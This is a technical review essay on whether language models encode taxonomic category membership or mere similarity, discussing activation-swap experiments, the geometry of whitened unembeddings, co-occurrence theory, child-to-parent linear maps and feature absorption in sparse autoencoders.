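Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the learned swaps only on hard pairs, those with dissimilar members, like the hose, or similar non-members, like the spear. The table compares the results with the models' accuracy when their activations are unchanged.

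| Model | Word use: no swap | Word use: swaps, all pairs | Word use: swaps, hard pairs | Odd-one-out: no swap | Odd-one-out: swaps, all pairs | Odd-one-out: swaps, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

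Swaps were less accurate on hard pairs for every model, especially with the odd-one-out measure. The researchers concluded that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models, meaning that the same part of the activation carries both.

I think the models' mistakes could explain much of this drop. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a spear as a garden tool. Copying its result from the spear prompt into another prompt should then produce "yes". But the causal graph uses the true answer, "no", so the swap counts as a failure even though it correctly transferred the model's result.

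Swap accuracy is therefore limited by how well the model does the task. Wu and colleagues make this point about their experiment, in which a model checked whether a price was within a range. The model was right 85% of the time, and swaps based on the best causal graphs were about as accurate. In the table above, the swap results for all pairs are likewise within 0.04 of the models' ordinary accuracy.

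The same is probably true of the hard pairs, but checking this requires each model's ordinary accuracy on those pairs alone. The overall figures don't provide that, though they are consistent with the explanation. About a third of the odd-one-out test pairs are hard, so if Gemma 2 9B got 67% of these and 94% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be the observed 85%. The other three models would need to get about 87% or 88% of the easier pairs right, which is also plausible.

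A simple test of this would use only pairs that the model answers correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on the direction of inheritance, but they don't describe doing so here. If swaps were still much less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, that would be evidence of entanglement. If the gap disappeared, the swapped part would carry the model's conclusion about membership, including its mistakes.

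Similarity would still matter in that case, because it probably helps cause the mistakes. But the drop on hard pairs doesn't show whether a model that confuses spears with garden tools has a separate representation of membership that is sometimes wrong, or a single representation that mixes membership with resemblance.

The researchers also trained swaps only on easy pairs, where membership and similarity predict the same answer. In every model, these swaps were much less accurate on hard pairs. This is consistent with the models relying on similarity, but the models' mistakes could have lowered these scores too.

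### From robins back to birds

Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the questions by swapping the nouns. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that all birds are. For true pairs of category and member, the swap changed Gemma 2 9B's answer from "yes" to "no" 49% of the time, but Gemma 2 2B's only 24% of the time. Some of the remaining "yes" answers may be reasonable guesses, since people also generalise from robins to birds. A differently worded prompt raised the smaller model's figure to 55%.

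The activations gave a clearer result in some models. The researchers took activation swaps that had correctly changed "no" to "yes", then reversed the nouns in both prompts. Swapping at the second noun still produced "yes" in only 7% or 8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B, but in 71% to 77% for Gemma 2 2B. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so similarity alone can't explain the larger model's result. The larger model's activations appear to distinguish a parent category from its member, at least for the pairs it answers correctly.

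### Do "birds" mean all birds?

The questions about daxable birds used "birds" rather than "all birds". A lower score for penguins could therefore just reflect the possibility that some birds are exceptions, as in Sloman's experiment on people.

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They adapted an experiment in which children are told that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have a new property, then asked whether a particular bear has it. They first checked whether ten models that accept both pictures and text could recognise the animals and understand "all" and "some". Like people, the two models they went on to test were most willing to extend the property after "all bears", less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears".

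That study tested different models from the ones Rodriguez and colleagues used, but its result suggests changing the premise to "All birds are daxable". A model that relied on membership should then give robins and penguins nearly the same score, so any remaining gap would be better evidence that similarity affects inheritance. Adding "all" still wouldn't justify extending a property of garden tools to a spear, because a fact about all garden tools implies nothing about other objects.

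### Learning a taxonomy from ordinary text

All these tests use models that have already learned about birds and tools, so researchers can't control what the training text contained. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* found that models tended to extend new properties by category membership, such as from robins to sparrows. But sparrows also resemble robins, and real text describes them in similar ways.

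Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing a taxonomy and adding it to the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The taxonomy arranged eight invented things in a three-level tree. The added text never named the categories. It only stated properties, and things on the same branch shared more of them. The invented facts made up roughly 2% to 4% of the text in the stage of training where they were added.

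The researchers also gave one of the eight things an extra property. The models learned to assign this property a higher probability for that thing's closest neighbour in the tree than they assigned to properties of more distant things. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the common properties from the training text. Predicting the next word is therefore enough for a model to learn that new properties tend to stay within a category.

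The experiment doesn't show whether the models used category membership, because things in the same category also had the most properties in common. Sloman's feature model would make the same prediction without any categories. To separate membership from similarity, the researchers would need to test something like a penguin among birds, which the text places in the category but describes differently from the other members.

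With the same amount of data, larger models spread properties within categories less than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise individual facts more quickly, so learning what connects them helps less. The larger models did learn the stated facts faster, which supports this explanation. The largest current models may still inherit properties well, since developers usually train larger models on more text, and models that had seen more ordinary text before the invented facts generally showed a stronger effect.

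The prompt could also override what the models had learned. Sobotka and colleagues gave two models repeated examples that grouped the invented things differently from the training text. As the examples accumulated, the models began to extend new properties according to the groups in the prompt.

### Writing out the missing step

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the next word, so their models could not write out any reasoning before answering. Many newer models do write out intermediate steps. Such a model could first write "A penguin is a bird" and then use that sentence to decide whether penguins are daxable.

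Having the model first write a sentence that states the category splits the task into recalling the correct category and applying the premise to it. The sentence could help with the second step because the model can read the link in the text instead of inferring it from the two nouns. It wouldn't correct a mistake in the first step. If resemblance leads a model to write "A spear is a garden tool", it will still get the wrong answer, even if it reasons carefully from that sentence.

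Of these experiments, COMPS comes closest to testing the second part, because its prompts already stated that a wug is a robin. The 2022 models often failed to use that statement when the prompt mentioned another animal between it and the question. The instruction-tuned 2024 models did better. Neither group wrote out its reasoning, so these results can't show how reliably a current reasoning model would use a sentence it had written itself.

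Some indirect evidence suggests that written reasoning helps. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models infer how typical an event is from how someone mentions it in conversation. Only 6 of 28 combinations of model and prompt made both inferences that people made, and 4 of those 6 were larger models that reasoned step by step. But this task is about events, and a model can't solve it by looking up a category.

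Even a model that always recalled that penguins are birds might still answer differently for robins and penguins, as Sloman found with people. A useful experiment would give the model the premise "All birds are daxable" and compare three conditions: the model answers at once, the prompt states that penguins are birds, or the model writes this itself before answering. If penguins still scored lower than robins after the model had written that penguins are birds, similarity would be affecting an inference that should depend only on membership.

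## Does the geometry of a language model encode the hierarchy?

The experiments with daxable birds test what a model infers from a category. Researchers can also check whether a model's vectors for robins, birds and animals are arranged in a way that matches the taxonomy. Park and colleagues did this and reported a simple arrangement in which each category has its own vector, and the difference between that vector and the parent category's vector is at right angles to the parent's vector. Other researchers have since questioned whether this arrangement reflects anything a model has learned about categories.

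### Output vectors and whitening

A language model has one output vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Researchers call these unembedding vectors. To choose the next token, the model computes a final activation h from the text so far and gives token y the probability

P(y) = e^(h · γ(y)) ÷ (sum of e^(h · γ(t)) over every token t)

where γ(y) is the output vector for y. Unlike activations, these vectors stay the same whatever the prompt. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 of them, each a list of 2,048 numbers.

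The model's predictions don't determine the angles between these vectors. Suppose we divide the first number in every output vector by 10 and multiply the first number in every final activation by 10. Every dot product stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions, but the angles between the output vectors change. Subtracting one fixed vector from all the output vectors also changes the angles but not the predictions, because it changes every token's score by the same amount. Anyone measuring angles therefore has to choose an origin and a scale for each direction.

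Park and colleagues chose these by whitening, which subtracts the average output vector and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average of γ)

The covariance matrix Cov(γ) measures how much the vectors vary along each axis and how their coordinates vary together. Suppose the vocabulary's vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation between the two. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Two words at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 before whitening. Afterward they are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

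Park and others chose whitening because they had argued in earlier work that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex it refers to, should be at right angles. Whitening is their estimate of the rescaling that makes this true.

### Why a child category should be at right angles to its parent

The theory starts from the requirement that adding an "animal" vector to the final activation makes animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds. A vector that favoured mammals would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

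Adding a vector ℓ changes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two words, y and z, by ℓ · (g(y) − g(z)). If the ratio of "cat" to "dog" is to stay the same, both words must have the same dot product with ℓ. The same goes for every other pair of animal words, and for every pair of words that don't name animals. With a suitable origin and length for ℓ, this gives

ℓ_animal · g(y) = |ℓ_animal|² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't

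On this theory, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Likewise, "penguin" would be exactly as much a bird as "robin", and "bat" would score 0 on the bird vector. The score depends only on whether something belongs to the category, not on how typical it is. Park and colleagues don't expect a trained model to follow this rule exactly, but they expect the members' scores to stay close to a common value.

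The right angles follow from the equal scores. Let the mammal vector be the average of the vectors for mammal words. All of these are also animal words, so each has a dot product of |ℓ_animal|² with the animal vector, and so does their average:

ℓ_animal · ℓ_mammal = |ℓ_animal|²

Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector then gives

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = |ℓ_animal|² − |ℓ_animal|² = 0

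The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a second part at right angles to it. The published proof relies on the requirement that adding the animal vector does not affect the choice between mammals and other animals, and it doesn't need averages.

In this invented example, three numbers represent each word. The animal vector is (2, 0, 0), the average of the four animals' vectors, and the mammal vector is (2, 2, 0), the average of the dog and cat vectors.

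| Word | Vector | Dot product with "animal" | Dot product with "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| Cat | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 8 |
| Robin | (2, −2, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Penguin | (2, −2, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| Chair | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two category vectors is (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to (2, 0, 0). This arrangement would suit a taxonomy because every mammal's vector contains the animal part. A system that attached a property to that part would also apply the property to dogs, without storing a separate fact that dogs are animals.

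### Tests on Gemma

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. A category's word list includes the words for all its subcategories, so "dog" is on the lists for both mammals and animals. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its list, looking for a direction along which the words have large and nearly equal values.

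They then scored the remaining 30%, dividing each dot product by the squared length of the category vector. On this scale, the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. For most noun categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Results were similar for verbs and for the larger model LLaMA-3-8B.

A category's words therefore share something that is also found in members the researchers hadn't used to identify it. But random words are an easy comparison, and penguins and bats would be a much harder test. The members' scores varied, but Park and colleagues didn't compare them with typicality ratings or score lookalikes separately.

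Another of their results suggests that near neighbours don't score 0. They found that sibling categories, such as birds and mammals, have similar vectors, which they attribute to the animal part that both contain. But if every bird word scored exactly 0 on the mammal vector, the average of the bird words would be at right angles to it, as (2, −2, 0) is to (2, 2, 0) in the invented example. Their category vectors aren't exact averages, but they describe them as similar to averages, so bird words probably score somewhat above 0 on the mammal vector, as one would expect if resemblance affected the scores.

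As predicted, a parent's vector was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, with a cosine close to 0 across the noun hierarchy.

Park and colleagues also added the difference between two category vectors to the final activation, as in the shift from plants to animals described earlier. They report three such shifts and the effect of each on a contrast that it should not change.

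| Shift | Change in its own log ratio | Contrast that should stay the same | Change in that log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

These are averages over many pairs of words, with standard deviations of roughly 1 to 1.5. They do not independently confirm the geometry, because the change in each log ratio is just ℓ · (g(y) − g(z)). The intervention measures the same dot products again, and an average near 0 for mammals and reptiles is another way of stating that two differences are at right angles. For this test, the researchers also estimated the vectors from complete word lists, which included the words they were testing.

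### Bleggs and rubes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal" (at right angles). They found the same pattern for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. They also found it for categories filled with random objects and for untrained output vectors with random values.

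Six tokens are enough to follow the argument. Call them a, b, c, d, e and f, and suppose the space has enough dimensions for whitening to put their vectors at right angles, each with length 1. (Subtracting the average actually leaves them slightly tilted, but this doesn't affect the right angles below.) Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that d, e and f are "rubes", and that a is a type of blegg called a "lant". If each category vector is the average of its members, then

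blegg = (a + b + c) ÷ 3

lant = a

blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

So the invented child is at right angles to its invented parent, as the theory requires. This result depends on using averages. If "blegg" were the sum a + b + c, its dot product with "lant" would be 1 and its dot product with itself would be 3, so the last line would be −2.

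The invented hierarchy also passes the shift test. Adding blegg − rube changes the log ratio of a to d by 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 but leaves the log ratio of a to b unchanged.

Gemma's 256,000 vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in 2,048 dimensions. But the cosine between two random vectors in that space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02, so even an invented hierarchy would approximately pass a test for right angles.

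The objection also applies to the shapes that Park and colleagues describe, in which sibling categories form a simple figure, such as a triangle for mammals, birds and fish. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, so it isn't surprising that Golechha and colleagues found the same shapes for random categories.

When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the right angles disappeared. Angles in unwhitened spaces can also be meaningful. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that angles between scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly in models' middle layers closely matched the correlations in people's ratings. This doesn't show that the unwhitened angles between output vectors are the correct ones, since many sets of angles are compatible with the model's predictions. But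 because the right angles depend on whitening, a control is needed to show that they also depend on what the words mean.

### What survives the controls

The two sides were not always discussing the same version of the paper. The critics originally objected to the version that Park and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop. Golechha and colleagues then repeated the objection in a slide, this time against the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The ICLR version includes three controls, some more informative than others.

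One control replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosines far from 0. Park, the paper's first author, cited this in a reply as evidence that the right angles aren't simply a result of having many dimensions. But unrelated vectors would also give cosines far from 0. If a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular unit vectors, then r · (c − r) = −1, and the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71. The control shows that real parents and children have something in common, but overlapping word lists would be enough to produce that.

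In the shuffling control described earlier, the shuffled vectors had the same right angles as the real ones when the word lists were complete. Park and colleagues prove that putting one list inside another is enough to cause this. Their formal definition of a hierarchy also requires only that one word list contain another, so lants and bleggs satisfy the theorem. The example does show, however, that such right angles are not evidence of learning.

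The remaining control combines shuffling with separate samples. For each category, the researchers independently chose 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all the words in the child's. Take the earlier example of 100 animal words with unrelated vectors of length 1, 50 of which name mammals. The animal vector is now an average of 70 words and the mammal vector an average of 35. On average, 24.5 of those 35 are also in the animal sample, which gives

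ℓ_animal · ℓ_mammal = 24.5 ÷ (70 × 35) = 0.010

|ℓ_animal|² = 1 ÷ 70 = 0.014

These would have to be equal for a right angle. Instead, the cosine between the animal vector and the difference is about −0.24, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for this control. With Gemma's real vectors, the cosines stayed near 0.

The real vectors pass because a mammal word missing from the animal sample still points partly in the same direction as the other animal words, while a blegg missing from the blegg sample doesn't point toward the other bleggs. I think this answers the strongest version of the objection, because it shows that whitening and overlapping lists can't explain the whole result and that Gemma's output vectors contain information about which words are animals.

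But resemblance alone could also supply that information. Suppose only that all animal words have vectors of length 1 and that any two have a cosine of 0.5. The average of 70 of these vectors has a squared length of 0.507, and an animal word outside the sample has a dot product of 0.5 with that average, which is 99% of the value needed for equal scores.

### Words that occur together

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a source for this similarity. They measured how often pairs of nouns occur near each other in English Wikipedia and compared this with chance:

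M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) ÷ ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. M is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often, and can't exceed 2.

On average, M fell roughly exponentially as the number of WordNet links between two words increased. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more than "tree" and "organism" do. Nava and Wyart's fitted curve gives an M of 0.57 for words one link apart, 0.17 for two links and 0.05 for three.

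This matters because the vectors that word2vec learns depend mainly on the leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. Word2vec is a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. An eigenvector is a set of weights, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, become the main axes of the word vectors.

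A table of invented similarities between four words shows how a tree can appear. The similarity is 1 between a word and itself, 0.5 between different words in the same branch, and 0.25 between words in different branches.

| | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

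Multiplying this table by the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1 for bird and for fish, and −1 for tree and for flower. The weights haven't changed, so their eigenvalue is 1. The full set is:

| Weights for bird, fish, tree, flower | Eigenvalue | What the axis separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | Animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Birds from fish |
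| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Trees from flowers |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones, although the table has no entry for "animal" or "plant". To get the word vectors, we scale each set of weights to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. This puts "bird" at (0.71, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and "fish" at (0.71, 0.5, −0.5, 0). We use their average, (0.71, 0.5, 0, 0), as the animal vector. Subtracting it from "bird" gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. Pairwise similarities have produced the geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

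Nava and Wyart proved a general version for regular trees in which the broader categories are also words, as long as similarity is positive and always falls with distance. The leading axis then varies only with a word's level in the tree. Among the axes that separate branches, the strongest axis for a broad split is at least as strong as the strongest for a finer split.

To test this, the researchers sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, such as trees of organisms, and compared the predicted axes with the actual ones. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma's output vectors matched the predictions much better than after the researchers shuffled the words. The match was also better than when they shuffled words only within each tree, so it depended on each word's position in the tree. With trees of 7 words, they could test 144 starting categories instead of 21, and most of these still matched better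 than after shuffling. In the middle layers of Gemma and a Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than after shuffling.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the test with separate 70% samples on vectors computed from the fitted curve, not taken from a language model. The similarity between two words' vectors therefore depended only on the number of links between the words. The cosines between parents and differences were again close to 0, though they varied more than Gemma's. They conclude that the geometry need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

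That conclusion is well supported, but the test created its vectors from distances in WordNet, so the tree was already built into them. The test shows that pairwise similarities are enough if they follow a tree. The evidence that ordinary text contains such similarities comes from a separate measurement of averages on Wikipedia.

Individual pairs of words depart from the average, and the cases of penguins and bats depend on these departures. On the fitted curve, two birds the same number of links from "robin" are equally similar to it, however unlike each other they are. Category membership and similarity therefore rarely conflict in the idealised theory. In real text, "penguin" may occur more often with "seal" and "ice" than with "robin", but this counts as noise in the theory.

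Nava and Wyart also make a stronger claim, that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results don't establish this for language models. The results show that co-occurrence could produce the geometry, but not that it alone did so in Gemma. Nava and Wyart also acknowledge that they haven't extended the theory to how transformers learn.

### Broad distinctions come first in training too

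The same eigenvalues can determine the order in which a model learns. Word2vec's training approximately adjusts the word vectors until their dot products match the table. If the vectors start out very small, the strength a of an axis with eigenvalue λ grows as

da/dt = a(λ − a)

in suitable units of time. From a starting strength of 0.01, an axis reaches half its final strength at time ln((λ − 0.01) ÷ 0.01) ÷ λ. In the four-word example, this is 2.6 for the axis that all the words have in common, 4.6 for animals and plants, and 7.8 for birds and fish. A model that learned this way would separate animals from plants before it separated birds from fish.

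Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied a related case in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), using supervised networks, which are given the correct answers during training. According to Nava and Wyart, this work describes how the branching points of a taxonomy can become separate features that the network learns to predict. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* summarises the 2019 result as a division of concepts into parts at right angles to each other across their properties.

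Properties can produce the same table as co-occurrence. Suppose each of the four organisms has one property shared by all four, one shared only within its branch, and two of its own. Birds and fish then share two of their four properties, and birds and trees share one, so the similarities are again 0.5 and 0.25. The eigenvalues and the order of learning are therefore the same as in the calculation above.

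One theory therefore starts from what things are like and the other from which words occur together, but either can lead to tree-like axes. Neither requires anyone to tell the network that a bird is an animal. If a model learns broad categories before narrow ones during training, this isn't evidence that it has learned the relation "is a kind of".

### Right angles with the bat in the wrong place

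If pairwise similarity can produce this geometry, a model could have the geometry and still misclassify penguins and bats. Suppose the bird vector is the average of the vectors for "robin", "sparrow" and "gull". The score of any other word x is then

bird · x = (robin · x + sparrow · x + gull · x) ÷ 3

which is its average similarity to three examples. In an invented case, "penguin" has dot products of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 with these words and averages 0.30, while "bat" has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25 and averages 0.35. The bat scores higher. With hundreds of words in the parent category, this mistake would barely affect the angle between "bird" and "animal", because that angle depends on averages over whole word lists.

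Park and colleagues' method can do better than a plain average because it is designed to find a direction along which a category's members have similar values. A crossed test could show whether that direction puts penguins above bats. A researcher could estimate the bird vector without using either word, do the same for many other atypical birds and lookalikes, and compare each word's score along the vector with how often the word occurs near the names of typical birds. If penguins scored higher than bats despite occurring less often near those names, co-occurrence between pairs of words wouldn't explain the difference.

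Symmetry also doesn't rule out using similarities to represent the taxonomy. The similarity between "robin" and "bird" is the same in both directions, but in Nava and Wyart's theory the leading axis varies with a word's level in the tree. A model could in principle combine a word's branch with its level to determine that robins are birds and not the reverse.

The origin of the geometry also doesn't determine how a model uses it. Training might first separate animals from plants because the words appear in different contexts, and later layers might then use that axis to predict which things breathe or move. The axis would then work as a membership variable, even though it began as a summary of similarities. Output vectors alone can't show whether this happens, because they don't record what the model's layers compute from a prompt. Any inference from "robin" to "bird" to "has feathers" would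 have to happen in earlier layers, before the model scores the possible next words. Sakata and colleagues add that the method of Park and colleagues can handle only single-token concepts, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth".

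## Can a parent category be found and changed inside a model?

Sakata and colleagues studied how a model gets from "dolphin" to "mammal" by examining the middle layers, rather than the output vectors, of four language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

### A map from child to parent

In Llama 3.1 8B, their linear map leads from the child's activation s, at the last token of its name in layer 12 of 32, to the parent's activation o in layer 21:

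o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W shows how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples, and b is a constant vector. Each step in each domain's hierarchy has its own map, so going from dolphin to Cetacea uses a different W than going from Cetacea to mammal.

Running the map backwards gives the parent's vector:

v = W⁺(o − b)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that, in Llama 3.1 8B, keeps only the 160 strongest of W's 4,096 directions. The researchers averaged v over the examples with that parent and scaled the average to length 1 before comparing it with new items.

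They used the same vectors to change the model's predictions. At every layer, they replaced the activation h at the end of the child's name with

h + β|h|(v_new − v_old)

where β sets the strength of the change. Unlike distributed alignment search, this adds a vector instead of swapping in part of another activation. The researchers changed Llama's answer for Hank Aaron from "baseball player" to "soccer player", but couldn't turn LeBron James into a tennis player.

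The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to a simpler method that uses the average activation of a parent's children as its vector.

| Domain | Correct parent: map | Correct parent: average of children | Prediction changed: map | Prediction changed: average of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
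| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The test items came from new branches, so the maps didn't just memorise pairs of names. A linear method can recover much of the information about an item's parent from the middle layers.

Changing the prediction was harder in some models than in others. On items that all four models answered correctly, the readout found an organism's correct parent 75% to 90% of the time. But the intervention worked on 65% of organisms in Llama 3.2 3B and only 12% in Qwen3 14B, the largest model.

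### A relation or a better prototype?

The map clearly does better than the average of a parent's children, but this doesn't rule out resemblance. A plain average weights every number in the activation equally, while the map discards most directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for mammals and −1 for fish, and the second is 3 for sea animals and −3 for land animals. The average of a dog and a horse is (1, −3), and the average of a trout and a cod is (−1, 3). A dolphin, at (1, 3), has a dot product of −8 with the mammal average and 8 with the fish average, so comparing it with the averages classifies it as a fish.

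A map that keeps only the first number classifies the dolphin correctly, scoring it 1 for mammal and −1 for fish. But it still compares the dolphin with prototypes, and it succeeds because it ignores habitat. A fairer baseline would average the child categories using only the directions that the map keeps, and it would also classify the dolphin correctly in this example.

A map fitted to one set of branches also works on others, which is the stronger evidence for a learned relation. If the model stored an unrelated prototype for each parent, we would not expect a map learned from European countries to work for Asian ones. However, a word's activation depends on the words before it. The activation for "Japan" comes from prompts that have already mentioned a Japanese city, so it may also carry some information about the city. If so, the vector for "Japan" is closer to an average of its children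 than the formula suggests.

The researchers also applied maps fitted on one domain to another. For many pairs of domains, the readout stayed fairly accurate, but the interventions became much less effective, and for some pairs they almost never worked. A map fitted to people and their occupations can't have learned what makes something a mammal, so part of the readout's accuracy on organisms may come from something more general than the relation "is a kind of", such as an association between the two names.

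The map's advantage in changing predictions also depended on the prompt and the model. With the multiple-choice questions used in the main experiments, the average of the children changed Llama 3.1 8B's predictions for organisms 18% of the time. With prompts of the form "a dolphin is a", the average changed them 55% of the time, compared with 80% for the map. In Qwen3 14B, the average changed predictions slightly more often than the map (54% against 47%), though the difference was within the variation between runs. The map was still much better at reading the correct parent in that model (80% against 48%), but this did not make it better at changing the answer.

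### The dolphin that became a fish

The readout could have placed the dolphin in Cetacea and then in "fish" at the next level, because each level has its own map and its own set of parent vectors. The maps connect only neighbouring levels, so the second answer presumably came from the activation for "Cetacea", not the one for "dolphin".

The readout's error doesn't show that Llama classifies dolphins as fish. Sakata and colleagues kept only the links for which the model had picked the correct parent from a short list. If the link from Cetacea to mammal passed this filter too, Llama had already answered "mammal", and only the readout was wrong. In that case, the model must have used information that a single linear map misses.

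The filter makes sense for testing a readout, because no readout can recover knowledge that a model lacks. But it removed many of the cases that matter most for this question. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 389 of the 461 organisms at the lowest level but only 48 of the 87 groups at the level above. A model that relied on resemblance would make most of its mistakes on atypical members and lookalikes, and the filter would discard those cases. The 72% accuracy on organisms therefore covers only links the model gets right.

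### Looking for categories without labels

Fitting a map or a probe requires a researcher to choose the categories in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for meaningful directions in a model's activations without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

latents = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

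rebuilt activation = W_dec × latents + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity in the latents, so that only a few are active for any input. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one concept, and that an "animal" latent will be active for every animal.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic problem with this approach, which it calls feature absorption. Some latents that seem to track a general concept don't activate for some of its members, because a more specific latent activates instead.

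A small example shows why training rewards it. Let a be a direction for "animal" and d a direction for "dog", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for a dog is a + d, and the activation for any other animal is a. Out of 100 inputs, 20 are dogs, 30 are other animals, and 50 are neither.

| Input | Number of inputs | Activation | Activity per input with separate latents | Activity per input with absorption |
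|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20 | a + d | 2 | 1 |
| Other animal | 30 | a | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total activity | | | 70 | 50 |

With separate latents, a dog activates both the animal latent and the dog latent. With absorption, the animal latent's encoder direction is a − d. For a dog, this gives (a − d) · (a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the animal latent does not activate, and the dog latent adds all of a + d by itself. Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but absorption needs less total activity, so training favors it. If every decoder vector must have length 1, the dog latent has to reach 1.41 to add the same amount. Total activity is then about 58, still less than the 70 for separate latents.

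Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version in which the dog latent takes over any fraction of the animal direction. The larger the fraction, the lower the sparsity penalty, with no loss of accuracy. In simulations where the general feature varied in strength, its latent stayed weakly active when the specific feature was also present, reaching 0.22 instead of 1 when the general feature was at full strength.

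### A silent latent is weak evidence of missing knowledge

The researchers demonstrated absorption in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model to name the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive for the word "short", although the model could spell it. A latent specific to "short" was active instead. Its vector pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

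They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on language models. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* adapts the measure to include partial absorption and cases where several latents together replace the general one.

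An autoencoder's "bird" latent may be active for robins but not for penguins because the penguin latent already contains the bird direction. A researcher could easily mistake this absorption for a typicality effect, in which the model represents penguins as less clearly birds. To check for absorption, the researcher can train a probe for "bird" and test whether the penguin latent's vector points partly along the probe's direction. If it does, removing that part should affect the model's answers about penguins.

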